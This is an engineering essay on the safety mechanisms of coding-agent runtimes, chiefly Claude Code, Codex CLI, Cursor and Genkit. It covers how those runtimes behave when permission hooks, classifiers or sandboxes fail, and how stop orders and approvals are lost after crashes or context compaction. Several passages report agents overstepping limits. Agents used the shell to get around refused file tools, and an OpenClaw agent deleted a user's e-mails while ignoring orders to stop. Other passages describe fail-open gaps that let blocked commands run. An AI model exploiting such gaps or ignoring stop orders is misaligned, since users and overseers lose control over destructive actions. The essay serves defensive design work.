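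In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the result fits what developers report about themselves.

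With these numbers, a routine prompt looks like a weak safeguard under the cost rule. If q is 1 in 1,000 and B and H keep their earlier values, failing open costs $5 per failed check and blocking costs about $2. Asking a person who catches 13.6% of harmful commands costs about $4.30, not counting the interruption.

Users might pay more attention to a rare prompt about a failed checker than to their sixtieth permission request of the day, though nobody seems to have tested this. But Anthropic finds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of individual permission requests. So when a check fails, it's probably better to explain which one failed and ask once about the rest of the job than to ask about each command.

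### Ending the run

If no person is available, the runtime eventually has to stop. Claude Code's auto mode returns each refusal to the agent as a tool result and tells it to look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface.

The checker in *GuardianAgentBench*, by Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), blocks permanently and alerts a human sooner, after two failed retries. The alert includes the full exchange and all the checker's feedback. Naik and colleagues tested the checker with Claude Opus 4.5 on 580 scenarios. With the checker, the agent passed 30 of the 151 scenarios it had failed without it, and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed. The low rate of harm suggests that blocking can cause fairly little disruption when the checker is accurate and its feedback explains the problem.

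Both sequences handle a guard's decision to block an action, and a runtime would need to adapt them for a guard that returns no decision. An agent can use feedback such as "missing user ID" to correct a call, but not a message such as "the checker crashed". The limit on repeated blocks is still useful. In one of the airline tasks, the agent failed all five trials because the same gate kept blocking it and it never found a permitted plan.

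For the command checker, a policy that uses all of these steps could look like this:

```
when the command checker fails:
    wait briefly and try it once more
    if it fails again:
        if the exact command is on the read-only list:  run it
        else if a person is present:  ask, and state that the checker is down
        else:  block, and give the agent the reason
    after 3 blocks in a row:  end the run and alert the owner
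```

The runtime has to apply the same policy to every route to the same effect. Zhong and colleagues count 77 reports of agents using the shell to get around a restriction on a built-in tool, for example by printing a file with `cat` after the runtime had refused to open it. If a broken guard blocks file edits while shell commands stay open, the agent may edit the files through the less protected shell.

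### Blocking halfway through a change

Suppose an agent has to stop a website, alter a database table that the site uses, and start the site again. If the checker fails after the second step, blocking the third would leave the website down, so blocking is the harmful choice.

The cost rule works here if B is set for the current situation. B was $2 while the agent was editing files. If the downtime costs $500 before someone notices, B becomes $500 and B/H rises to 1/10, so the runtime should allow the restart unless the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11. A fixed policy for each guard can't account for this, because the cost of blocking the same command changes from one minute to the next.

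One remedy is to check the whole sequence before the first step. If the checker approves every command in advance, its later failure doesn't matter, as long as the runtime executes exactly those commands and nothing relevant has changed in between. A builder can also let a few recovery actions, such as restarting a service or undoing a migration, go ahead when the check fails. Claude Code similarly doesn't apply its block-on-failure setting to Stop hooks, which run when the agent is about to finish, presumably because a broken hook could otherwise keep the agent from ever finishing.

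Where possible, it's better to make the change easy to abandon. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. If a check fails halfway through a refactoring, the runtime can block the action at once, because the original files are still intact. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%) and needed less input from the user. But staging covers only files, so it can't hold back an e-mail or a change to a database on another server.

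### Kubernetes' failure policy

The same choice has existed for years in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines. Each change to the cluster is a request to a central API server. Before accepting a request, the server can send it to an admission webhook, an outside web service that checks or edits it. A validating webhook does the same job as an agent's command checker.

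Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* (version 1.35) describes a `failurePolicy` setting for each webhook. `Fail` rejects the request if the webhook returns an error or doesn't answer in time, and `Ignore` lets the request continue. The default policy is `Fail`, and the default timeout is 10 seconds.

An example in that documentation splits one checker's requests between two webhooks. Most go through a webhook set to `Ignore`, but requests that change who has access to what go through one set to `Fail`, since a mistake there could do far more harm. Users with a special "breakglass" permission bypass the second webhook, so a trusted person can still act while it is down. Kubernetes (2022) suggests more generally that critical controls should fail closed and less critical ones should fail open.

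`Fail` can block legitimate requests when the check itself breaks. In September 2020, the UK's Ministry of Justice (2020) found that one of its clusters was rejecting every request to create an ingress, the rule that routes outside traffic to a service. A new component had failed to start because of a resource limit, and the webhook that depended on it couldn't respond. Teams couldn't put new services online until engineers fixed the fault, which took 3 hours and 17 minutes.

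Blocking actions can even prevent the repair of a failed check. Gatekeeper, a policy checker from the Open Policy Agent project, runs inside the cluster it protects. If the cluster loses every machine, Gatekeeper can't run until one is added, and adding one requires Gatekeeper's approval. An administrator can fix this by deleting Gatekeeper's webhook configuration, because Kubernetes never sends changes to webhook configurations through webhooks. Similarly, an agent runtime needs to let the user, but not the agent, repair or disable a broken checker without that checker's approval.

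Partly for such reasons, Gatekeeper 3.17 overrides the default and ships with `Ignore`. KEDA 2.13, another add-on, does the same, according to its *Admission Webhooks*. Gatekeeper relies on a later audit to find anything that got through. That is reasonable when an administrator can remove a bad setting the next day, but an audit can't restore a directory that an agent deleted.

For webhooks that edit requests, Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends failing open and then validating the final result. An agent runtime could do the same with a hook that rewrites commands. If the hook fails, the runtime keeps the original command, and the checker examines the final command before it runs.

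Kubernetes also counts webhook errors separately from real refusals, so an administrator can see whether a webhook is strict or broken. But the counter covers only rejected requests, so it misses the failures of a webhook set to `Ignore`. A webhook that fails open therefore needs a separate alarm, especially just after installation, when Kubernetes recommends starting an editing webhook with `Ignore` so that a configuration mistake doesn't disrupt the cluster. An agent's command checker could start the same way, provided that someone changes the setting once it works.

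## What do current agent runtimes do when a hook fails?

Claude Code, Codex CLI (OpenAI's coding agent) and Cursor each let a tool call continue after at least some kinds of hook failure. OpenClaw blocks the call, and Kubernetes similarly rejects a request by default when the webhook that checks it fails. Anthropic documents Claude Code's rules in enough detail to trace a single failure from start to finish.

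### Exit codes and deadlines in Claude Code

Claude Code treats a command hook's exit code of 0 as success, 2 as a refusal and any other code as a failure of the hook. According to Anthropic's hooks reference of 25 November 2026, a hook that exits with code 0 can still block an action by printing a refusal, and code 2 blocks a tool call even if the hook also printed an approval. A missing script, a timeout or JSON that Claude Code can't parse also counts as a failure. After a failure, the action goes ahead on most events.

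Before a tool call, "goes ahead" means the call moves on to the remaining permission checks, as if the hook had returned no decision. If a hook prints a valid JSON refusal and then fails with exit code 1, Claude Code can still apply the refusal.

A hook that exits with code 2 doesn't always block the action. Claude Code can run a hook when it is about to ask the user for permission, and that hook can answer on the user's behalf. If the hook exits with code 2 but prints no decision, Claude Code asks the user as usual.

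When a hook is a web service, Claude Code treats any status outside the 200s as a failure of the hook. A policy server that answers `rm -rf` with 403 "Forbidden", the usual status for a refusal, therefore doesn't block the command. To block it, the server has to return a success status and put the refusal in the body of the reply.

Claude Code gives command, web-service and tool-server hooks a default deadline of 600 seconds on most events, so a checker that hangs before a shell command holds up the agent for ten minutes. Claude Code then cancels the checker, discards its output and passes the command to the other permission checks, so the command may still run without this checker's verdict. OpenClaw's default deadline at the same point is 15 seconds. A Claude Code user can set a shorter deadline for each hook, but this also cuts off more checkers that are slow but working, and by default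 the command continues each time.

### What `onFailure` changes

Claude Code 2.1.295 and later let the user reverse the default for a command or web-service hook. For the command checker, the entry in the settings file could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "command",
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/check-command.js"],
  "timeout": 10,
  "onFailure": "block"
}
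```

With this setting, a failure has the same effect as exit code 2 on most events that can block. A failed check before a tool call blocks the call, and a failed check on a user's prompt blocks the prompt. Claude Code counts each of these as a failure:

- The hook can't start.
- A command hook exits with a code other than 0 or 2, even if it printed an approval.
- The connection to a web service fails, or the service returns a status outside the 200s.
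- The hook reaches its deadline.
- The hook returns JSON that Claude Code can't parse or that doesn't match the expected format.

Plain text from a command hook isn't on the list, so Claude Code can miss a refusal. Suppose the user's shell profile prints "Welcome back" whenever a shell starts, and the checker then prints a correct JSON refusal and exits with code 0. Claude Code reads the greeting and the refusal together as plain text and finds no decision. Plain text isn't a failure, so `onFailure` has no effect and the command continues. If the checker instead refuses with exit code 2, the call is blocked regardless of what the script printed.

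The setting also doesn't apply to guards that run as tools on an MCP server. If such a guard has to fail closed when its server is down, its author can rewrite it as a command or web-service hook. The setting doesn't help command hooks that run in the background either, because Claude Code continues without waiting for them to finish.

Stop hooks ignore the setting for a different reason. Blocking an agent that is about to finish sends it back to work with the hook's message as its next instruction. That makes sense if the hook found failing tests, because the agent can fix them. But Anthropic points out that the agent can't repair a missing hook script, so it would presumably meet the same error every time it tried to finish. Claude Code ends the turn after Stop hooks have sent the agent back eight times in a row, but the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that kept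 attempting repairs might never reach eight.

The drawback is that a broken Stop hook lets the agent finish without the check. Letting it finish seems right when the hook runs tests, because the user can run them later. A hook that must prevent an irreversible action should run before the tool call that performs it.

### The command checker with its script missing

Suppose someone deletes the checker's script but leaves its entry in the settings file. The agent then tries to run `rm -rf /tmp/build`, and later `ls`. No other hook returns a decision.

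| Situation | `onFailure` unset | `onFailure: "block"` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `rm -rf`, with shell commands approved in advance | Claude Code deletes the directory | Claude Code blocks the command |
| `rm -rf`, without advance approval, user present | Claude Code asks the user | Claude Code blocks the command |
| `rm -rf`, without advance approval, in a session that can't show prompts | Claude Code denies the command | Claude Code blocks the command |
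| `ls` | Claude Code lists the files | Claude Code blocks the command |

The setting matters most in the first row. In the second and third rows, another safeguard is still in place, so a missing checker does less damage.

As the last row shows, blocking stops even a harmless command. A user can limit this drawback by telling Claude Code to start the checker only for commands that match `Bash(rm *)`. A missing script would then block `rm` commands but not `ls`, because the hook can fail only when Claude Code tries to run it. But the checker would also not run for other commands that delete files, such as `unlink`, so the filter would weaken a checker that looks for more than `rm -rf`.

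### Exceptions to the default

Some Claude Code hooks follow different rules even when nobody has set `onFailure`. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation of 21 and 25 November 2026.

| Hook | What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent SDK callback before a tool call | It raises an exception | Sends the call to the other permission checks |
| Agent SDK callback before a tool call | It reaches its deadline | Blocks the call |
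| Tool-server hook before a tool call | Claude Code can't read the answer | Blocks the call |
| Tool-server hook before a tool call | The server isn't connected, or the tool returns an error | Sends the call to the other permission checks |
| Command hook before a tool call | It prints an approval, then leaves a background process attached to its output | Blocks the call |
| Hook before a requested model switch | It reaches its deadline | Blocks the switch |
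| Hook before a requested model switch | It exits with code 1 and prints no valid JSON | Switches the model |
| Hook that creates a worktree | It fails or returns no path | Reports an error and creates no worktree |
| Hook that edits the text on the user's screen | It fails or reaches its deadline | Shows the original text |

A worktree is a separate working copy of a project in which an agent can make changes without touching the user's copy. The worktree hook replaces Claude Code's usual way of creating this copy, so if the hook fails, the agent has no separate copy to work in. Continuing in the user's own directory would let the agent change the files that the worktree is meant to protect.

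The display rule can expose secrets. Anthropic suggests using a display hook to hide API keys and internal hostnames in the agent's replies. If the hook's script crashes because a program it needs is missing, Claude Code shows the keys and reports the failure only in its debug output, so someone sharing their screen would have no warning.

The rules for Agent SDK callbacks, which are functions in a builder's own program, are harder to justify. Claude Code blocks the tool call if a callback hangs but not if it crashes, although in both cases the callback has returned no decision. For callbacks that check a user's prompt, Anthropic explains that a timeout blocks the prompt because the callback may be a policy gate that must not fail open. The same reasoning applies to a crash.

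A builder can remove the difference with the SDK's `onFailure` option (`on_failure` in Python), which Anthropic offers in version 0.3.317 and later for TypeScript and 0.2.177 and later for Python. A callback that returns nothing counts as a failure, so a function with a forgotten return statement blocks every call that reaches that point. To make no decision about a call, the function has to return an empty object. It is more dangerous for a function to catch its own errors and then return an empty object, because the runtime treats the result as a success and lets the call continue. Catching errors this way is good practice in a logger, but in a guard it prevents `onFailure` from blocking the call.

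If the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support the option, the SDK reports an error at startup and sends nothing to the model, so the builder learns about the missing protection before the agent does anything.

Before Claude Code 2.1.273, if a hook callback timed out when the agent was about to stop, Claude Code also discarded the decisions of the other hooks on that event. A timeout could therefore cancel a working hook's decision to keep the agent running. Later versions treat the timed-out callback as having returned no decision and keep the other hooks' decisions.

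### Windows without Git Bash

On Windows, the failure policy can depend on whether the user has installed Git Bash, which provides a Unix-style shell. Without it, Claude Code runs shell-style hooks in PowerShell, where a hook written for Bash may fail. A failed command hook can then block a tool call even though nobody has set `onFailure`.

If the user later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same hook goes back to letting calls through when it fails. A user who installs it for an unrelated reason wouldn't expect it to change a safety rule. Setting `onFailure` explicitly keeps the policy the same on every machine.

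`onFailure` has no effect when a checker is never called. Without Git Bash, Claude Code sends the agent's shell commands through a tool named PowerShell instead of one named Bash. A checker registered only for "Bash" doesn't match, so Claude Code never tries to start it. Anthropic recommends registering such a checker for both tools.

File paths cause a similar problem. On Windows, hooks receive paths with backslashes, so a checker that looks for `/src/` in a path never finds it. The script runs, finishes on time and approves an edit it should have refused.

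### A space in a path

A launch failure can go unnoticed for a long time. Mercer's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127?* describes issue 81458, a user report that eleven hooks, all meant to run before tool calls, missed 6,865 invocations in one session. Each time, the session recorded exit code 127, which usually means that the shell couldn't find the command, and the tool call went ahead.

The cause was an unquoted path containing a space. If the project is in `/home/ana/my project` and the hook's entry is `$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR/.claude/hooks/guard.sh`, without quotation marks, the shell splits the path at the space, tries to run a program called `/home/ana/my`, and fails. The script still works when someone runs it by hand from inside the project, and Claude Code's `/hooks` menu still lists the hook, because the menu shows configured hooks whether or not they have ever run.

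The total comes to about 624 missed invocations per hook, so if the hooks all covered the same tools, the agent made roughly that many calls without them. The figures deserve some caution because Todd Mercer is a pen name for a team at Aident, which sells tools for agents. The article also doesn't report what the eleven hooks were meant to prevent or whether any harmful call got through. However, the mechanism matches Anthropic's description of what happens when a hook can't start.

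The immediate fix is to quote the path or, better, to give Claude Code the program and its arguments as separate items, as in the settings entry above. With separate items, Claude Code starts the program directly, so no shell splits the path.

Mercer also recommends a small wrapper script that checks whether the guard and the programs it needs are present, and exits with code 2 if they aren't. This works in versions without `onFailure`, but it covers fewer failures. If the path to the wrapper is wrong, the wrapper can't start either. Once its checks pass, the wrapper runs the guard, and if the guard crashes with code 1, the call still continues. `onFailure` covers both cases because the runtime applies it from outside the script.

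### Codex CLI, Cursor and OpenHands

According to *Hook Gotchas*, a developer's blog post of 4 July (Vaughan, 2026), Codex CLI uses similar exit codes. A hook that runs before a tool call returns code 0 to allow the call and code 2 to block it. Code 1 means that the hook malfunctioned, so Codex logs an error and runs the tool anyway. Vaughan also counts missing dependencies and timeouts as malfunctions, and explains that Codex runs the tool by default because a working agent with a broken hook is preferable to an agent that is completely stuck.

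That preference is sensible for a formatter, but the same rule applies to a script meant to keep passwords out of files. Vaughan advises using exit code 2 for every deliberate refusal. An author can also have the script catch its own errors and exit with code 2, but this fails if the script never starts.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex starts all matching command hooks at the same time, so a checker that refuses a command can't stop a second hook from starting and causing side effects. Codex also won't run a command hook until the user has reviewed and trusted it, unless an administrator manages the hook. This protects people who download a project containing a malicious hook, but a checker shipped with the project also does nothing until the user trusts it.

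Cursor may run a command that a hook tried to block if the hook's reply is malformed JSON. A user of version 2.5.17 on macOS reported such a case in the forum thread *beforeShellExecution hook*. The hook exited with code 0 but printed malformed JSON, and Cursor ran the command. The user's workaround was to build the reply with `jq`, which produces valid JSON, instead of pasting the command's text into a template. This suggests that characters in some commands, such as quotation marks, broke the template. If so, an attacker who could influence a command's text might be able to keep the hook from blocking it.

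In a reply, someone who appears to work at Cursor agreed that "fail-open behavior is the wrong default" for security hooks and had passed the report on to the team.

Another thread, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, describes a problem on Windows, where Cursor puts a byte order mark (an invisible character that identifies a text encoding) at the start of the JSON it sends to hooks. Many JSON parsers reject this character, so a guard that uses one can't read its input and ends up allowing commands. A reply mentions a `failClosed` option for Cursor hooks but implies that it won't work correctly here until the user fixes the encoding. If so, turning on the option may not be enough to make a broken guard block commands.

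OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, documents an example hook in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. If no model is available, or the reviewer doesn't produce a valid decision, the hook allows the action. The stated aim is that an internal error should never block the agent.

These defaults compare as follows for checks made before an action:

| Runtime | Failure | Default result | Evidence |
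| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, command hook | Crash, timeout or invalid JSON | The call goes to the other permission checks | Official documentation, November 2026 |
| Codex CLI | Exit code 1 or timeout | The tool runs | Third-party blog, July 2026 |
| Cursor 2.5.17 | Invalid JSON with exit code 0 | The command runs | User report, confirmed in a reply |
| OpenHands, example reviewer | No model, or no valid decision | The hook allows the action | Official documentation, undated |
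| OpenClaw | Exception or timeout | OpenClaw blocks the call | Official documentation, October 2026 |

The rows show that a guard may fail differently when a team moves it to another runtime. For example, a checker that relies on OpenClaw to block commands after a crash would let them through in Claude Code until someone set `onFailure`. The rows don't rank the products by safety, because they describe somewhat different failures.

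### When a permission classifier gives no answer

Claude Code is stricter when its own classifier fails. In auto mode, it denies the call if the classifier's reply doesn't parse or if a separate safety check refuses the request to the classifier. A user's hook can normally permit the agent to retry a denied call, but Claude Code ignores that permission in these two cases.

Claude Code fails closed when its own classifier returns an unreadable verdict, but generally fails open when a user's hook does. A plausible reason is that the classifier replaces the permission prompt, so often nothing else would check the call, whereas a hook usually has other checks behind it. That reason doesn't apply when a user has approved all shell commands in advance and relies on a hook to catch the dangerous ones, because the hook is then the last check too. It still fails open unless the user has set `onFailure`.

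The reviewer in OpenHands does the same kind of job as the classifier but has the opposite default, allowing the action when the reviewer fails. Under the cost rule, this default makes sense only if the mistakes the reviewer catches are minor or another check would catch the serious ones.

### When the sandbox can't start

A sandbox can also be unavailable, for example because the operating system lacks a feature it needs. The runtime must then either run the command unconfined or refuse to run it. Claude Code's `onFailure` setting applies only to hooks, so it doesn't control this choice, and Anthropic's hooks reference contains no rule for a missing sandbox.

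Many people stop approving each command because the sandbox limits what a command can do. If the runtime then runs commands without the sandbox and still approves them automatically, the user loses both protections. Restoring the approval prompts would be a reasonable fallback when someone is there to answer them, but refusing the command is safer in an unattended run.

Hooks alone can't replace a missing sandbox. In Claude Code, hook commands run outside the sandbox, so a hook that checks commands still works without it. But that hook can only allow or block a command before it starts. It can't stop an approved build script from writing outside the project, which the sandbox was meant to prevent.

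### What a failed hook leaves in place

If a runtime lets a tool call continue after a hook fails, the user's safety depends on which other protections are active. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 coding agents for ten mechanisms, such as network isolation, lists of forbidden commands, path restrictions and a read-only mode. They classify 27 of the agents as open-source and 13 as closed-source. Their evidence dates from 31 August 2026 or earlier.

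The survey covered 400 combinations of product and mechanism. It confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 and was absent in 83. The evidence for the other 112 was insufficient or conflicting. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off by default, 64 are on by default but can be turned off, and 32 are always on.

The total includes one mechanism of the ten, automatic approval, that removes a protection instead of adding one, so off is the safer setting. It is off by default in 26 of the 30 products that have it. Excluding it from the total, 83 of 175 confirmed protections are off by default, or about 47%.

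The survey found read-only mode in 31 products, but it is off by default in 30 of them, so it rarely helps when a hook fails unexpectedly. Permission controls for MCP servers and other external tools are on by default in 22 of the 29 products that have them. Audit logging is on by default in 20 of 22, but a log only helps people find out afterwards what happened.

These defaults work best for a user who is present and has changed few settings. If that user's command checker crashes, a permission prompt will often still appear. The same crash is much more dangerous for someone who has turned on automatic approval for an overnight run, because that removes the prompt and they may not have turned on any of the optional restrictions.

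Three language models and two researchers rated each combination independently, and a rating was accepted if at least three of the five agreed. The researchers settled the remaining 18 cases with a third colleague. The two researchers agreed closely (0.911 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the models agreed less (0.669). Both figures exclude "unknown" ratings, so they don't measure agreement on whether the evidence was good enough to decide. Zhu and colleagues count Claude Code as open-source, but they relied on an unofficial copy of its source code recovered from a published package.

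The survey doesn't rate what happens when a hook fails, or when any of the ten mechanisms fails. Of its ratings for closed-source products, 53% are "unknown", compared with 16% for open-source products. For many closed-source products, public evidence doesn't even establish which protections are active during normal operation.

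## Which safety settings must survive a crash, a restart or a summary?

An agent can lose a protection partway through a run even if no hook fails. The runtime may restart without restoring the user's refusals, or compaction may replace the early conversation with a summary that omits a rule. The table lists eight kinds of safety-relevant state and where runtimes typically keep them.

| State | Usual location | What can lose it | What to assume if the runtime can't read it |
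| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission mode | Settings file or memory | A restart, or an edit to the file | The mode that asks before each action |
| Approvals | Memory for one session, a file for standing grants | A restart | Not approved |
| Refusals | A file for standing rules, the conversation for single refusals | A restart or compaction | Still refused until the user answers again |
| Stop orders | Memory | A restart that resumes unfinished work | Stopped |
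| Spending limits | Settings for the cap, memory or a log for the amount spent | A restart that resets the total | Nothing left to spend |
| Sandbox status | The operating system, for each process | Starting a new process without the sandbox | No sandbox |
| Whether a person is watching | Memory | A restart, or the person leaving | Nobody is watching |
| Rules given in conversation | The model's context, with a copy in the stored transcript | Compaction | No side effects until the runtime reloads the rules |

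The defaults in the last column follow the fail-safe principle of refusing access unless something grants it. The user can restore a lost approval by answering one more prompt, but losing a refusal lets the agent do what the user has already forbidden. A runtime that can't save everything reliably should therefore save the restrictions first. These defaults will sometimes halt a harmless overnight job, and a run that crashed halfway through a change may still need to take recovery actions.

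### Checking what is true now

Sandbox status and the user's presence describe the current situation, so a saved value may be out of date. If the runtime crashes at 6 p.m. and restarts at 3 a.m., a stored note that the user is present is probably wrong. The runtime should check both again.

Joshi's card P5 covers the user's presence. The runtime treats a turn as watched only if a message typed by the user started it, and in an unwatched turn it immediately refuses anything that would need approval. Joshi tags both clauses "Believed", meaning he has reasons for them but hasn't fully confirmed them. He uses "Tested" for a clause that passed a test in his own runtime and "Open" for one that is unresolved or false there.

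One of his options lets a continued turn keep its earlier status after a restart. This is convenient after a ten-second restart but risky after a nine-hour one, so a time limit would help. Under the stricter rule, however, an overnight job that pauses at a usage limit may resume in a more restricted mode that blocks every command no rule allows.

### Recording an action before it runs

Under card S1, the runtime logs each tool call with side effects before starting the tool, and logs each result before showing it (Tested). If a crash leaves any calls without a recorded result, the runtime either gives each of them a stand-in result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or refuses to continue until the person resolves the uncertainty (Tested).

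A call that never started should instead get the result "not run". That clause is Open because Joshi's runtime also marks such calls as unknown after a crash. This is the safer mistake, since it only makes the agent check for an effect that never happened.

In these tests, "written" means that the runtime handed the record to the operating system. The record survives if the runtime dies, but a power cut can still erase it. Forcing each record onto the disk prevents that but takes longer. A runtime could force only the records most dangerous to lose, such as intended payments, stop orders and withdrawn approvals.

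### A crash after a payment

Suppose an agent pays a $400 invoice:

1. The runtime logs that it is about to pay invoice 1182.
2. It sends the request to the bank.
3. The bank makes the payment.
4. The runtime receives the confirmation and logs the result.

The runtime crashes between steps 3 and 4. After the restart, the log contains the intention but no result. The log would look the same if the runtime had crashed between steps 1 and 2, before the bank received anything.

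If the runtime retries, it may pay twice. If it assumes that the payment failed, the agent will report the invoice as unpaid, and the user may pay it by hand. The runtime would also return $400 to the budget, although the agent may already have spent it. If the runtime assumes that the payment succeeded, the supplier may never get the money.

An idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request, solves this if the bank supports it. The runtime creates the key before step 1, logs it with the intention and sends it with the payment. After the restart, the runtime sends the same request with the same key, without needing to know whether the first payment went through. If the bank has already paid, it returns the original result without moving any money. Otherwise, it makes the payment.

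The runtime must give each payment its own key and reuse that key for every attempt. If the resumed model issues a new tool call and the runtime creates a new key for it, the bank treats the retry as a second payment. If the key is based only on the invoice number, the bank would ignore a legitimate second instalment. The bank must also still have the key on record when the retry arrives.

Many tools, including most shell commands, accept no such key. The runtime or the agent then has to check first whether the action already took effect, for example by looking at the account's list of payments. A payment in progress may not appear there yet, so if the check is inconclusive, the runtime should ask a person. Until someone settles the question, it should count the $400 as spent.

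### Rebuilding settings from the log

Joshi's log is append-only, which means that the runtime adds entries and never changes old ones. It can then rebuild everything else from the log. This works for safety settings too if the runtime logs every change to them:

```
09:00  mode: ask before shell commands
09:05  user approves "npm test"
09:20  user refuses "git push"
09:40  user withdraws approval of "npm test"
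```

Reading these entries in order gives the right settings: the agent has to ask, it has no approvals, and it may not push. (The runtime must only read the old tool calls, because running them again would repeat their side effects.)

A crash can cut off the last line of the log. Joshi's runtime skips the damaged line and keeps the complete ones (Believed). That is sensible for a conversation, but for approvals it would restore the one that the user withdrew at 09:40. When the end of the log is damaged, the runtime should treat all approvals as withdrawn, because the missing entry could have withdrawn any of them.

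A runtime needs to record a deliberate stop separately from a crash. Joshi describes a runtime that marks a run as crashed and keeps that mark even after a person deliberately stops the run, so the next restart continues the work the person stopped (Believed).

### Approvals that expire, and grants the agent can't edit

Two copies of a runtime must not write to the same log. One way to prevent this is a lease, which is permission to write that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it. If the holder crashes, the lease expires without any cleanup.

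Joshi describes leases only for the log, but a runtime could also use them for approvals, which would then expire unless renewed. Suppose a user lets an agent deploy software for one hour, and the runtime crashes after 20 minutes and restarts the next morning. The approval will have expired by then, whereas one with no expiry time could let the agent deploy while nobody is at work. Only the user should be able to renew the approval, since the agent could otherwise extend it indefinitely.

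Expiring approvals also leads to more prompts, and Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often after seeing many prompts. Expiry therefore makes more sense for deployments than for `npm test`. Refusals and stop orders shouldn't expire at all, because an expired refusal works like a permission.

Card P8 requires the runtime to save standing grants, which are approvals meant to last, in a file that the model can't write in any mode, and to show the user what a grant covers before saving it (Tested). Joshi's test tries to write the file with the runtime's own file tools and from a sandboxed shell. Both attempts matter because a runtime may block its editing tool while a shell command can still change the settings in the user's home folder. A grant to leave the sandbox applies only to the same command, byte for byte (Tested). Every refusal sent to the model must name its source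 and state that the action did not happen (Tested).

A runtime can also keep grants only in memory. The model then has no file to edit, and a restart removes the grants, which is the safe way to fail.

### Spending limits

The runtime must preserve both the spending cap and the amount already spent. If an agent has spent $18 of a $20 cap and the runtime resets the count to zero, total spending can reach $38.

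Card S6 requires the total to count every request the model's provider billed, including failed attempts, exactly once. The runtime must never show an unknown price as zero, and a capped run must stop at or just after its cap. All three clauses are Tested. Joshi's runtime will not start a capped run if the model's price is unknown. But its background calls, such as those made by a model-based checker, are not included in any task's cost (Open). The card covers only the cost of using models, so payments like the $400 invoice need a separate limit.

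### What Genkit restores after a failed turn

Genkit, Google's open-source framework for building agents, saves snapshots from which a run can resume. According to Genkit's undated page *Agent error handling*, when a turn fails in the Go version, Genkit keeps the rounds of tool calls that the turn completed and identifies the snapshot to resume from. For example, if an agent looks up an order, checks the stock, and then loses its connection to the model, the developer can send an empty input and the agent will continue without repeating the first two steps. The JavaScript version does the same.

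If one tool in a round returns an error, Genkit discards the whole round, including calls that succeeded, because a conversation can't end with an unanswered tool request. Suppose the model requests a payment and an order lookup in the same round, and the payment succeeds but the lookup fails. The resumed conversation contains neither call, so the model may well pay again. Joshi's stand-in results also prevent unanswered requests, but they keep the record of the payment. A Genkit developer can reduce the risk by having the lookup return "order not found" as an ordinary result instead of an error.

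Genkit's Python and Dart versions go back further, to the end of the last completed turn. The Python version also drops changes that the failed turn made to the developer's custom state. If a tool had deducted $400 from a budget stored there, the deduction disappears, even though the bank has received the payment request and may have paid it.

These rules cover errors that the process survives. If the process dies during a background run, Genkit reports the run as "expired", and the developer has to restart from the snapshot taken before the run. The payment crash would therefore also erase the rounds the run had completed.

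Genkit's *Sessions and state* (undated) lists message history, custom application state, artifacts, session identity and snapshot lineage as parts of an agent's state. Restoring the message history also restores any rules given in conversation. The list doesn't include permission modes, approvals or stop orders, so a developer who needs them has to store them, for example in the custom state. The code that calls the agent sets turn limits and usage budgets, and should presumably set them again when it resumes the session.

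Two other Genkit behaviors could remove restrictions without an error. When a user stops a run, Genkit saves it as a resume point with the status "aborted", so a program that automatically resumes every unfinished run would undo the stop. Genkit also accepts an unknown session ID and starts a new conversation under it. The in-memory store described in Genkit's *Session stores* keeps snapshots only in process memory, so after a restart the old ID would lead to an empty conversation with none of the user's rules. Resuming by snapshot ID is safer because an unknown snapshot ID produces an error.

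### Rules lost in a summary

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting old messages and ignored several orders to stop. Willison (2026) quotes her explanation: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also relies on her account. She had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wasn't sure she had found them all.

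Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted no e-mails in 100 sessions before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without approval in 30 of them. Compaction may not explain the whole difference, because the agent also received a message after compaction prompting it to continue. However, the agent deleted e-mails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the rule, compared with 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it.

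*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar split with seven models. The agents had rules, such as a ban on e-mailing anyone outside the company, and then received a request that would break one. With the full conversation in context, no agent carried out the request. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. A closer check of 81 compacted episodes found that agents never broke the rule in the 18 episodes where the summary had kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where the summary had dropped it.

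Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably exaggerates the effect. When he varied the length, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones. Compaction increased violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but increased violations of norms that the models already follow, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. It therefore mainly threatens the restrictions that users and companies add themselves.

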